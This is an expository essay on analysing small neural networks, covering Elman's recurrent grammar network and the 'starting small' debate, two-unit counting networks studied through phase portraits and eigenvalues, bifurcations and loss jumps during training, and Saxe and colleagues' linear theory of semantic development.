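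A component can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance, as component 11 shows. Components are ordered by variance, so the eleventh can account for at most one eleventh of the total, or 9 per cent, and a plot of the two largest would have left it out. But 70 components give 2,415 possible planes, and some may show a pattern by chance. Elman reports that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

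Changing the network's state would be a more direct test of whether it uses component 2 to track the subject's number. If it does, moving the state along that component after "boy who boys chase" should switch the predicted verb from singular to plural. Elman's plots show that position correlates with grammar, but they do not test this. He also says the grammar itself is in the weights, which determine how each word moves the current state to the next one. The paths show the results of those weights for the chosen sentences, but not which weights keep the embedded "boys" from overwriting the main subject.

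### Failure on the full language, and two remedies

Elman had staged the training because his first networks failed, a result he presented in *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* (1991) and developed in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). In the later paper, he reports that networks trained on the full mixture from the start did not master even the training sentences. A network might make the main verb agree with a distant subject but get the agreement wrong between an adjacent noun and verb in the relative clause.

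One remedy was to introduce complex sentences gradually. Training had five phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences, and the share of complex sentences rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The final scores were again 0.177 and 0.852. The plots also use the same component numbers as those of 1991, which a separately trained network would be unlikely to reproduce. Both sets of plots probably come from the same network, in which case one of the two descriptions of its training, with four phases or five, must be inexact.

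The other remedy left the sentences mixed and restricted the network's memory. Every few words, Elman set all the context units to 0.5, which erased the trace of earlier words.

| Phase | Words between erasures | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4–5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5–6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6–7 | 5 |
| 5 | no erasures | 5 |

The network eventually did as well as one trained on graded sentences. Elman attributed this to the short memory filtering the data. The network can learn from simple sentences and short fragments, while anything that depends on more distant words is effectively noise. This would also explain why the first phase took longer. Elman preferred this version as a model of childhood because children hear complex sentences from the start, but their memory improves as they grow.

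Elman ran 1,000 random sentences through a successful network and a failed one and plotted their hidden states in three dimensions. In the successful network, two of the dimensions encoded depth of embedding and the third encoded number. The failed network's states varied more and were less sharply distinguished. He took this to mean that the failed network had found a partial solution that did not reflect the grammar.

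The comparison is between finished networks and relies on visual inspection. Any network that predicts badly would also be expected to have messy states, so the plots do not show what caused the failure. Elman's explanation is that the graded network first acquired directions for number and verb type and then built on them. PCAs at the end of each phase could have tested this by showing whether those directions were already present after phase 1 and stayed much the same afterwards. The paper reports only that the states have no discernible structure before training.

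### Why growing weights might make early learning last

Elman explains why order matters by describing several properties of learning by backpropagation. One is that a few examples can fit many rules. In his example, 101101, 000000 and 001100 belong to one class, and 010110, 111011 and 000111 belong to the other. The first class could be the symmetric patterns, those with an even number of 1s, or those with a 0 in fifth place. A network that has learned the wrong rule cannot go back to its earlier examples, because it stores only their effect on the weights. It also cannot switch abruptly to a different rule, because each training step changes the weights only slightly.

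The slope of the logistic function makes the problem worse. At activation a, the slope is a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. This is why wrong signs could persist in the symmetry detector. Early in training, when a is near 0.5, the slope is about 0.25. As weights grow, activations move towards 0 or 1, and the slope falls to about 0.05 at an activation of 0.95 and 0.01 at 0.99.

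Suppose a hidden unit's total is 0.5 early in training, which gives a slope of 0.235. If all its weights and its bias grow sixfold, the same input produces a total of 3 and a slope of 0.045. The same error then changes the unit's weights only about a fifth as much. Training has made the unit less able to learn, which researchers now call loss of plasticity. In Elman's account, networks are therefore most flexible when they have seen the fewest examples. Simple sentences help because they provide the right examples then.

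By the same logic, starting small helps only if the early data lead the network toward the right solution, and it can otherwise do harm. If a network learning exclusive-or sees the pattern with both inputs on only late in training, the three earlier patterns fit the simpler rule "at least one input is on". Elman reports that the network typically learns this rule and then cannot adapt to the fourth pattern.

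The argument is plausible but incomplete. Elman did not report how large the weights became in his networks, or how many units were near the ends of their range. The slope is also only one factor in the error signal. Very small outgoing weights slow a hidden unit's learning too, as in the balance-scale network. Growing weights remove this obstacle while reducing the slope, so a network may be most flexible some way into training, not at the start.

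### Clark's generalisation and its limits

In *Representational Trajectories in Connectionist Learning*, the philosopher Andy Clark draws a broader hypothesis from these experiments. He argues that in some domains the solutions to certain problems are building blocks for solving others. A network learns such a domain efficiently only if something makes it solve the building-block problems first. Otherwise, its attempts at the hard cases obscure the regularities in the easy ones. Clark calls the sequence of solutions a representational trajectory.

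His other example is Dennis Norris's attempt to train a network to name the day of the week for any date. A standard network learned a fifth of the dates in a 50-year period by rote and failed on the rest. Norris then divided the task among three smaller networks, one for the dates of a base month, one for the shift from month to month, and one for the shift from year to year. He trained each in turn and stopped its learning before starting the next. The combined system was about 90 per cent accurate. But Norris had to know the solution beforehand, whereas Elman's memory limit separated the easy cases automatically.

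Clark points out that the memory limit worked because a window of a few words happens to contain the sentences that teach agreement and verb types. In another domain, a short window might select useless fragments, or misleading ones, as in exclusive-or. He suggests that language may be a special case because it may have evolved to suit young children's limited perception and memory.

Clark also raises the problem of unlearning, where new examples can erase old knowledge because networks store different facts in the same weights. Norris avoided this by stopping the learning in each finished part. Clark argues that Elman's graded training avoided it by continuing to include simple sentences, which made up 75 per cent of the second phase.

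One network can show both unlearning, where early learning is too easy to erase, and the opposite effect of growing weights, which make early learning too hard to change. This is possible because a unit near 0 or 1 for some inputs may be near 0.5 for others. Which effect dominates depends on how much the new sentences use units that are still flexible. The slopes of the hidden units at the end of each phase would have provided evidence on this.

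### Networks that did better with the full language

Rohde and Plaut tried to reproduce the advantage of starting small and found the opposite. They trained networks of the same size on a similar grammar, with and without added restrictions on meaning. For example, only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. Some of their languages, like English, also applied these restrictions between a noun and its relative clause.

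One group of networks trained for 26 passes on the language in which 75 per cent of sentences were complex. The other group, the graded one, made five passes at each of 0, 25 and 50 per cent, then 11 at 75 per cent, for the same total. With six languages and 20 runs per condition, there were 240 runs. Networks that started at 75 per cent did better overall, and the graded group did not do better in any of the six languages. Grading particularly hindered learning in the language without restrictions on meaning, which was the closest to Elman's.

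These networks had also learned the language reasonably well. Their average error per word on the language closest to Elman's was 0.024, compared with 2.6 before training. Elman measured error differently, so his scores are not comparable with these. Rohde and Plaut's averages also include only the best 16 of the 20 runs in each condition, so they don't show whether one method failed badly more often than the other.

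Rohde and Plaut's fuller report, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), extended the conclusion to limited memory. Neither remedy was necessary, and both became a hindrance as the languages became more like English. One reason may be that restrictions on meaning give the network clues that link the main clause to the embedded one. If "dog who Mary walks" is possible but "girl who Mary walks" is not, the clause's content helps the network retain the noun.

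The two sets of experiments used different training settings.

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | within ±0.001 | within ±1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum | none | 0.9 |
| Outputs | separate logistic units | scaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss | squared error | divergence from the target |

The small starting weights may have made the full language harder to learn. In Elman's network, a word passed through a layer of ten units before it reached the main hidden layer. With no weight larger than 0.001, replacing one word with another could change a hidden unit's activation by at most about 0.000001. At the start of training, the hidden layer's activations would therefore be nearly the same for every word and carry almost no information about earlier words. The error signals passing back through these weights would also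 be tiny. This is far from the early flexibility in Elman's explanation.

The starting weights alone may not fully explain the failure, because Elman wrote that he had repeated both the failure and the success with different starting ranges, learning rates, momentum values and architectures, although he did not list the values. The loss may also have contributed. With squared error and logistic outputs, the slope also weakens the error signal at the output units, whereas with Rohde and Plaut's choice it does not. Elman had noted that a different loss could remove this problem for output units but not for hidden units.

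This doesn't affect the 1991 PCA, which describes a network that did learn the language, but it weakens the claim that such a network must start small. It therefore also weakens the use of Elman's results to explain why children learn languages so well. Rohde and Plaut suggest that recurrent networks learn simple regularities before complex ones without any help. One could test this by pausing a network's training on the full language at several points and checking whether number and verb type appear in its hidden states before depth of embedding.

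Rohde and Plaut had concluded that a network could learn grammar from the statistics of correct sentences, without built-in knowledge specific to language. Marcus (1999) replied in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, which has the same main title as their paper, and shifted the published exchange to whether simple recurrent networks can remove the need for domain-specific learning devices. That question concerns what a learner must have before training begins, and a network could succeed on the full language without settling it.

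## A counting network and its phase-space portraits

Elman's plots showed how a network's state changed as it read a sentence, but not how the weights produced those changes. He and Janet Wiles later called that analysis "suggestive at best" and turned to a network small enough to analyze in detail. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained networks with two hidden units on strings of n *a*'s followed by n *b*'s, such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. With only two hidden activations, a flat plot can show the network's whole state.

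### A task that requires counting

The network receives one letter at a time and predicts the next. It cannot predict when the *a*'s will stop, but after the first *b*, the next letters must be n − 1 more *b*'s and then the *a* that begins the next string. Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that no machine with a fixed number of states can do this for every n, because it would need a different state for each n. Embedded clauses pose a similar problem, since each subject needs its own verb later.

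Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks, each with two input units, two output units, and two hidden units connected to themselves and each other. The training set had 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, most of them short. They used backpropagation through time, which carried the error signal back through eight earlier steps.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of success here. A network that repeats its input is wrong only at the two changes of letter in each string, so it would correctly predict 69 per cent of the 2,298 letters in this training set. *Recurrent network learning AnBn*, an informal note about a similar attempt, reports about 85 per cent accuracy for a network that had learned only to do this. The useful measure is the longest string on which the network gets every prediction right after the first *b*.

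After two million training letters, four of the 20 networks handled strings up to n = 12, and one reached n = 18, well beyond its training. Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activation rose or fell steadily with each *a*.

### A counter that halves and doubles

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in under a constant input. It is an attractor if nearby states move towards it and a repeller if they move away. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one step multiplies a small displacement from the fixed point along a particular direction, called the eigenvector. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range. A negative eigenvalue also moves the state to the other side of the fixed point at every step.

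An idealised counter starts each string at distance 1 from a fixed point. Each *a* halves the distance and each *b* doubles it. Three *a*'s reduce the distance to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and three *b*'s bring it back to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the output unit predicts a new string whenever the distance exceeds 0.7, it does so after the third *b*. In general, n *a*'s and m *b*'s leave a distance of 2^(m−n), which first returns to 1 when m = n. The fixed point is an attractor with eigenvalue 0.5 under *a* and a repeller with eigenvalue 2 under *b*.

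The two rates have to match closely. If each *b* multiplies the distance by only 1.8, the distance after n *b*'s is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.73 for n = 3 but 0.66 for n = 4, so the counter fails at n = 4. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 extends its range to n = 6, but with a threshold below 0.45 it would signal the end of *aabb* one letter early.

The trained networks that generalised best differ from this ideal in several ways, including having negative eigenvalues, which make the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other. With eigenvalues of −0.5 and −2, three *a*'s and three *b*'s take the state from 1 to −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, 0.25, −0.5 and 1. This makes the counter more tolerant because the second-to-last state is always on the wrong side to trigger the output. The threshold can therefore be as low as 0.25, and the mismatched counter (now with eigenvalues of −0.5 and −1.8) works up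 to n = 13 instead of 6.

The trained networks also shrink displacements around one point and expand them around another, mostly using a different hidden unit for each. Wiles and Elman compare this to a spring that one unit winds up during the *a*'s and the other unwinds during the *b*'s. Because the logistic function is curved, the rates of shrinking and expansion are constant only near the fixed points.

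### From weights to a portrait

To draw the portrait, an analyst freezes the weights and holds the input letter constant. Elman's equation for the recurrent network, with the logistic function applied, then shortens to

hᵢ(t) = σ(Σⱼ uᵢⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + cᵢ),

where u holds the recurrent weights, and cᵢ combines the bias with the weight from the current letter. Each letter has its own c and therefore its own portrait. The axes are the two hidden activations, and an arrow at each point shows where the next step leads.

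Repeating the step until the state stops changing finds an attractor. To find repellers as well, the analyst must solve for fixed points, the states that the equation leaves unchanged. Linearising then replaces the logistic curve with its slope at the fixed point. This gives a matrix with entries hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)uᵢⱼ, whose eigenvalues describe how small displacements from that point change. The portrait shows activations, but the fixed points and eigenvalues follow from the weights.

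An invented example with one hidden unit shows how the same weights can both shrink and expand displacements. Let the unit's weight to itself be −5, and let c be −0.39 under *a* and 2.5 under *b*. Under *a* the fixed point is at about 0.2, where the eigenvalue is −5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.8. Under *b* the fixed point is at 0.5, where the eigenvalue is −5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.25. The fixed point is an attractor under *a* and a repeller under *b* because the unit is on a flatter part of its curve under *a*. One step of shrinking near the first fixed point offsets one step of expansion near the second, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

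But this unit cannot count. After several *a*'s its activation is very close to 0.2, and the first *b* moves it to about 0.82, far from the repeller at 0.5. The tiny displacement that encoded the number of *a*'s has almost no effect on the activations that follow.

A second hidden unit makes this problem solvable. In the successful networks, the fixed point under *b* is a saddle, which attracts states along one line and repels them along another. If the attractor for *a* lies on the saddle's attracting line, the distance between the two points shrinks toward zero during the *b*'s. Only the displacement left over from the *a*'s grows along the repelling line, as counting requires.

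### Which eigenvalues allowed longer counts

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, gives the largest eigenvalues for four networks with this architecture. The last column shows the product of the two eigenvalues, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Network | Longest n | Eigenvalue under *a* | Eigenvalue under *b* | Product |
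|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

Only networks 2 and 4 counted well beyond the training strings, and both have closely matched rates. In network 2, which had trained on strings up to n = 11, the attractor for *a* also fell almost exactly on the saddle's attracting line. The technical report proposes that matched rates and this alignment explain the success.

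Networks 1 and 3 used a more intuitive method, in which one hidden unit changed steadily during the *a*'s and the other during the *b*'s. When network 1 processed nine *a*'s, it signalled the end of the string on the eighth *b*. Network 1 had no repeller under *b*, so the value 0.832 comes from the place where the state changed most slowly.

Four networks are a small sample, and the conditions were derived from the same networks they explain. The eigenvalues are also of little use for predicting performance on short strings. An idealised counter with an eigenvalue product of 0.34 would fail almost immediately, but network 1 reached n = 8, presumably because its state was usually too far from the fixed points for the linear approximation to hold.

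There is better evidence that small errors in the weights limit how far such a network can count. Wiles and Elman extended their best network's range from about n = 21 to n = 85 by slightly adjusting the recurrent weights by hand. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues collected about 200 successful sets of weights, and all of the networks used oscillation. They clustered the weights and found eight main groups. These matched the eight equivalent orderings and signs of the exclusive-or network's two hidden units, so the networks had essentially the same solution.

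This uniformity depends on the training procedure. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles replaced backpropagation with an evolutionary search that made small random changes to the weights and kept those that improved counting. In 18 of 50 runs, the network learned to count to at least 12. Eleven of these networks had positive self-connections and did not oscillate, six oscillated, and one had one positive and one negative self-connection. The non-oscillating networks counted with two attractors instead of an attractor and a saddle, and one of them went from counting to n = 33 to counting to n = 45 after a single change. The matched eigenvalues therefore describe the solution that backpropagation usually finds, but other solutions can also generalise.

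The solution extends beyond this one language. Network 2 also predicted the end of *aabaabbb*, although it had never trained on strings that return to *a* after a *b*. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) published a fuller study, *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, and *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended the work to tasks in which networks also copy and store counts.

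### How training finds a counter and loses it

More training did not make the counters more reliable. After one million letters, nine of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks handled strings up to n = 7. After three million, none succeeded beyond n = 11, and many of those that had generalised earlier had gone back to repeating their input. Tonkes and colleagues report a more detailed experiment, in which 100 networks were each trained on 10,000 strings and tested after every string. Only 13 ever counted correctly up to n = 12, and none did so in more than 20 of its 10,000 tests. An analyst who saved only the final checkpoint would probably have missed the solution.

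One reason is that good counters lie close to a bifurcation, a point where a small change in the weights creates or destroys a fixed point or changes its stability. To tell many values of n apart, the network must shrink displacements slowly. After ten *a*'s, an eigenvalue of −0.4 leaves 0.0001 of the original displacement, while −0.7 leaves 0.028. But at −1 the attractor becomes a repeller, and the state starts to alternate between two values. Bodén and colleagues found that one hidden unit had to be just on the attracting side of this border under *a*, and the other just on the repelling side under *b*.

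Bodén and colleagues also tracked the weights during training. At first the weights moved smoothly towards the region where counting is possible. Near the border their changes became irregular, and eventually large simultaneous changes in a bias and an input weight pushed the network out of the region. When the researchers calculated the slope of the error for many settings around a successful network, it varied wildly in size and direction near the border. This happened even when they added up the error over all the training strings, so the changing order of the strings cannot be the only cause.

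A network can also lose the solution while its portrait stays the same. In one experiment, Tonkes and colleagues gave networks all the weights that determine a successful network's hidden activations, and kept those weights fixed. Training could change only the output weights, which set the line between predicting *a* and predicting *b*. Some of these networks succeeded after as few as 70 strings, but they too lost the solution. No bifurcation could have occurred, because the hidden dynamics never changed. Tonkes and colleagues think the many short strings pulled the line too close to the saddle, which caused errors on long strings.

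Small coordinated changes to the weights may be safer than independent ones. Bodén and colleagues found that three weights tended to vary together across the successful networks: the one from the *a* input to the first hidden unit and the two between the hidden units. Adjusting these weights together by hand made learning much more stable, but the researchers tried this in only one network.

### Bifurcations and jumps in the loss

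The connection between bifurcations and unstable learning goes back at least to Doya's 1992 work on networks with a single recurrent unit. Suppose a unit has a weight of 10 to itself, starts at an activation of 1, and should stay high. With a bias of −6.8 it settles at about 0.90, but with a bias of −6.9 the high attractor has merged with a repeller and both have disappeared, so the activation eventually falls to about 0.001. If the target is 1, the final loss jumps from 0.005 to 0.5. Recovery is also slow, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at such low activations.

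The effect depends on when the loss is measured. At −6.9 the activation stays above 0.8 for eleven steps before it collapses, because it passes slowly through what researchers call a ghost, the place where the attractor used to be. A five-step training task would show no jump.

*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a class of recurrent networks made of ReLU units, the slope of the loss becomes infinite at one type of bifurcation. In this type, an eigenvalue reaches 1 while the fixed point moves off to infinity. For example, if a unit's next state is λ times the old one plus 1, its fixed point is 1/(1 − λ). As λ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the fixed point rises from 10 to 100, and its slope with respect to λ rises from 100 to 10,000. In another type of bifurcation, where a fixed point reaches the boundary at which a ReLU unit switches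 on or off, the slope of the loss goes to zero. The first result doesn't apply to the counting networks, because logistic activations cannot go to infinity.

Eisenmann and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron, and traced one of the steep jumps in its loss to the first type of bifurcation. The network had produced realistic spikes shortly before, but at the bifurcation its state diverged towards minus infinity. A training method that keeps pulling the network's state towards the recorded data can prevent this type of bifurcation. The earlier evidence they cite is mixed, as one study did not find a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while another found large slopes at bifurcations.

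A sudden improvement doesn't require a bifurcation either. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, trained networks to output 0 during a delay and then switch to 1. The loss stayed high for a long time and then dropped abruptly. In a 100-unit network whose recurrent weights they had restricted so that one variable described its dynamics, they found exactly one fixed point after every epoch. A ghost had appeared instead of a new fixed point, and it held the state back for the length of the delay. A higher learning rate turned the ghost into a real fixed point, and the network got stuck there and never switched to 1.

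Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, explain why learning near a bifurcation can help one task and harm another. When an eigenvalue is close to 1 or −1, the effect of a small weight change accumulates from step to step instead of fading. Changes along the corresponding direction (or two directions, for some oscillations) then dominate the error signal. One of their networks had to settle at a fixed point from some starting states and follow a loop from others. Around training step 8,800, its loss on the fixed points fell abruptly while its loss on the loop rose. Their calculation predicted the direction of most such changes, but they warn against assuming that every jump in the loss is a bifurcation.

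### Portraits of larger networks

A portrait of two hidden units shows their state exactly, without projection, and an analyst can use it to predict how the network will handle new strings. But each portrait covers only one input letter and one checkpoint, and the analyst has to add the output line separately.

With 70 hidden units, as in Elman's network, the analyst has to choose a projection, and PCA may give the wrong directions for counting. In network 2, sixteen *a*'s would shrink a small displacement to 0.4 per cent of its original size, yet this remainder determines when the string should end. Such a small difference could easily be invisible in a plot of the largest components.

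In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak proposed using a computer to search the full space for states where the network's speed is zero or very low, rather than looking for fixed points on a plot. The search starts from many states and reduces the squared speed step by step, much as training reduces the loss. The analyst then linearises around each point found and reads the eigenvalues as in the two-unit case. The search includes slow points because a ghost can control the network's behaviour without being a fixed point.

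The search can miss points that none of its starting states lead to, and Eisenmann and colleagues add that such numerical methods give only approximate answers and often scale poorly. Dinc and colleagues point out that for long delays, the speed at a ghost may be too low for a numerical search to tell it from a true fixed point. This matters for the delay task because a network at a ghost eventually responds, while a network at an attractor never does.

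Eisenmann and colleagues developed a search that finds the exact fixed points of ReLU networks. For any given pattern of on and off units, such a network is linear, so its fixed points can be found by solving linear equations. The algorithm guesses a pattern, solves the equations, and checks whether the solution has the same pattern. If not, it uses the solution's pattern as its next guess. The neuron model had 20 hidden units and so about a million possible patterns, but the search usually tries only a small fraction of them. It also finds cycles, including the 39-step cycle behind the model's spikes. However, there is no general guarantee that it will find all fixed points and cycles quickly, and it does not work for logistic units.

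Complete portraits of large networks remain rare. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes its own analysis of a high-dimensional system as uncommon. The paper's network stores memories as attractors. Bifurcations during learning created memories, but also produced false ones and erased old ones.

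## A semantic network whose weight changes can be derived

The descriptions of the counting networks cover their finished weights, and researchers had to run the training to find out how those weights developed. For one network, researchers can calculate in advance how the weights will change. It is a simplified version of David Rumelhart's 1990 model of how people learn about living things, which Timothy Rogers and James McClelland developed in a 2004 book.

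### Plants from animals, then birds from fish

Rumelhart's model stores facts such as "a canary can fly". It has an input unit for each of eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). Each output unit stands for an attribute. When "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and keep the other output units off. The item units feed a hidden layer called the representation layer. This layer and the relation units feed a second hidden layer, which feeds the outputs.

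The network has to learn that a robin is more like a canary than like an oak from the attributes they share, because nothing in the input indicates it. Rogers and McClelland tracked this learning by clustering the representation layer's activations at successive points in training. The clusters first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

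This order is called progressive differentiation. McClelland and Jenkins noted in 1991 that learning in Rumelhart's model resembled a pattern Frank Keil found in children's judgements of which statements make sense. Some children accepted "the rock is asleep" but not "the rock is an hour long", as if they had separated objects from events but not yet living things from other objects.

The trees are built from activations, but in this network they also reflect the weights almost directly. Only one item unit is on at a time, so the total input to each representation unit is the weight from that item unit, plus any bias. Items with similar outgoing weights therefore have similar activation patterns. This would not be true of NETtalk, where seven letters contribute to every total.

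Differentiation can temporarily make the network worse. Munakata and McClelland tracked the output "has leaves" for the pine, which has needles. From about epoch 600 to epoch 1,300, the output stayed near 0.45, roughly the proportion of training items that have leaves. When the network began to separate plants from animals, it treated the pine like other plants, and the output rose to about 0.65. The output fell only after the network separated the pine from the other plants.

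Rogers and McClelland chose most of the attributes by hand, a limitation they acknowledged. The hierarchy is therefore already in the training data, but this doesn't explain why the network learns it from the top down. Gureckis, in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, describes a version that starts from raw pixels.

### Splitting the training data into modes

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) answers this question for a network with linear units, whose activation equals their total input. The network also leaves out the relations, so it has to produce all of an item's properties at once. Its output is W²W¹x, where x is the item pattern, W¹ is the input-to-hidden weights and W² is the hidden-to-output weights.

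The product W²W¹ is a single matrix, so a network without a hidden layer could compute the same thing. The hidden layer affects only how the network learns.

In a hypothetical example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, all four items share one property (they grow), the two animals share four others, the two plants share another four, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. (Saxe and colleagues' simulation had seven properties; this example has 13 because that gives rounder results.) A table of items and properties has a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere. SVD splits this table into four modes, each of which links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties.

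| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.61 |
| Animals against plants | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The animal-plant mode is stronger than the two below it because it accounts for more of the table. It covers the eight properties that only animals or only plants have, while the canary-salmon mode covers just flying and swimming.

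### The equation for one mode

If training starts from small random weights, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Let c₁ be the strength with which the first weight matrix carries a mode to the hidden layer, and c₂ the strength with which the second carries it on to the outputs. The network's overall strength for that mode is a = c₁c₂. Gradient descent on the squared error then gives

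τ dc₁/dt = c₂(s − a) and τ dc₂/dt = c₁(s − a).

Here t is training time in epochs, and s is the mode's strength in the training data. The constant τ, which sets the speed of learning, is one divided by the learning rate in this example. Each layer learns in proportion to the strength of the other, which is how McClelland and Jenkins had explained the slow start in the balance-scale network.

The product rule of calculus combines the two equations into τ da/dt = (c₁² + c₂²)(s − a). Small random weights make c₁ and c₂ roughly equal, so each square is about a, and

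τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor a makes growth slow at the start, when the mode is weak. The factor s − a makes it slow again at the end, when little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the strength at the start of training and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. At t = 0 the formula gives a₀, and for large t it approaches s. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which a mode reaches half its final strength:

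t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.01, the animal-plant mode (s = 3) reaches this point at (τ/6) ln 299, or about 0.95τ. The canary-salmon mode (s = 1) reaches it at (τ/2) ln 99, or about 2.30τ. At a learning rate of 0.01, these are epochs 95 and 230.

Without a hidden layer, the equation is τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the strength of the mode. The error, s − b, isn't multiplied by the mode's current strength, so learning is fastest at the start. Both modes reach half strength at about 0.69τ, so the network learns broad and fine distinctions at the same time.

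### A temporary belief that salmon can fly

The same curves explain why the network first predicted that the pine has leaves and later stopped. Each mode contributes to every prediction in proportion to its current strength. For "salmon can fly", the first mode eventually contributes 0.25, because one item in four flies. The animal-plant mode adds another 0.25, raising the prediction to 0.5, because half the animals fly. The canary-salmon mode subtracts 0.5, which brings the prediction to the correct value of zero.

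| Time | Animal-plant mode (share of final strength) | Canary-salmon mode (share of final strength) | Prediction that salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 1τ | 57% | 7% | 0.31 |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 2τ | 100% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 0.10 |
| 4τ | 100% | 97% | 0.02 |

The prediction never reaches 0.5, because the correcting mode is already growing. The total error over all items and properties falls throughout, even while this particular error gets worse. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to false beliefs that children cannot have learned from direct experience, for example that worms have bones. They also prove that a linear network without a hidden layer never shows this kind of temporary increase in error.

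The equations also predict how the network will generalise a new fact to other items. Suppose someone teaches it that the salmon has property x by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output unit. Other items then get the property to the extent that their hidden patterns resemble the salmon's. If the network has learned the first two modes but not the finer ones, the output for x is 1.00 for the canary and 0.09 for the rose. After full training, these outputs fall to 0.54 and 0.07. The network's generalisations become narrower with training, as children's do with age.

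### How sudden the transitions are

Saxe and colleagues show that as a₀ approaches zero, so does the share of total training time that a mode takes to rise. They conclude that transitions can be arbitrarily sharp. This is correct as a limit, but getting near it requires very small starting weights.

For a mode with s = 1, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent of final strength takes about 2.2τ, whatever the starting strength a₀. The wait before the rise lengthens as a₀ shrinks, but only logarithmically. It is 1.2τ when a₀ is 0.01, which is shorter than the rise, and 3.5τ when a₀ is 0.0001, the value in Saxe and colleagues' simulation. For the rise to take only a tenth of the total time, a₀ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸.

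With ordinary starting weights, this equation gives an S-curve with a noticeable plateau but no jump. More abrupt changes in behaviour need another cause. In the balance-scale network, for example, the scoring turned a small change in the outputs into a different answer.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires linear units and gradual learning, with τ/s much longer than one epoch even for the strongest mode. This holds in the example, where τ/s is about 28 epochs for the first mode at a learning rate of 0.01.

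The two layers must also start with roughly equal strengths. If c₁ starts at 0 and c₂ at 1, a mode with s = 1 initially grows about 50 times as fast as one that starts from a balanced a₀ of 0.01, and the plateau disappears. The imbalance persists because the two equations keep c₁² − c₂² constant. Saxe and colleagues add that their solution does not apply to a network that starts training with substantial knowledge.

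Finally, the inputs must be uncorrelated. Giving each item its own input unit meets this condition, but using photographs does not, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

Whether the network learns broad distinctions first depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues derived this order for properties that pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch, because broader distinctions are always stronger in such data. They also constructed data in which lower-level groups, such as birds and fish, differ so sharply from each other that the finer distinction is stronger, and the network learns it first.

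The gap in learning time between broad and fine distinctions can also shrink. If each of the four items had 20 properties of its own instead of one, the strengths of the animal-plant and canary-salmon modes would be 5.3 and 4.5. The modes would reach half strength at 0.59τ and 0.68τ, and an analyst with few checkpoints could easily miss which came first.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

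Saxe and colleagues' main evidence that the theory extends to nonlinear networks is a visual comparison. They place a plot of how the hidden patterns in Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network changed over training beside a plot calculated from the linear theory. In both, the items start together and branch apart in the same order. The two networks had different training data, so the comparison supports the predicted order but not the predicted timing.

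Some agreement is expected early in training because the logistic function is nearly a straight line for small totals, σ(z) ≈ 0.5 + z/4. The approximation gets worse as the weights grow and the totals get larger. At z = 1, the line gives 0.75 and the function gives 0.73, but at z = 3, the line gives 1.25 and the function gives 0.95.

The linear theory fails from the beginning on some tasks. In the symmetry detector's task, no single input correlates with the answer. With the averages subtracted, every mode has a strength of zero, so the equation predicts that the network will learn nothing about the inputs. The 1986 network learned the task because its hidden units were nonlinear.

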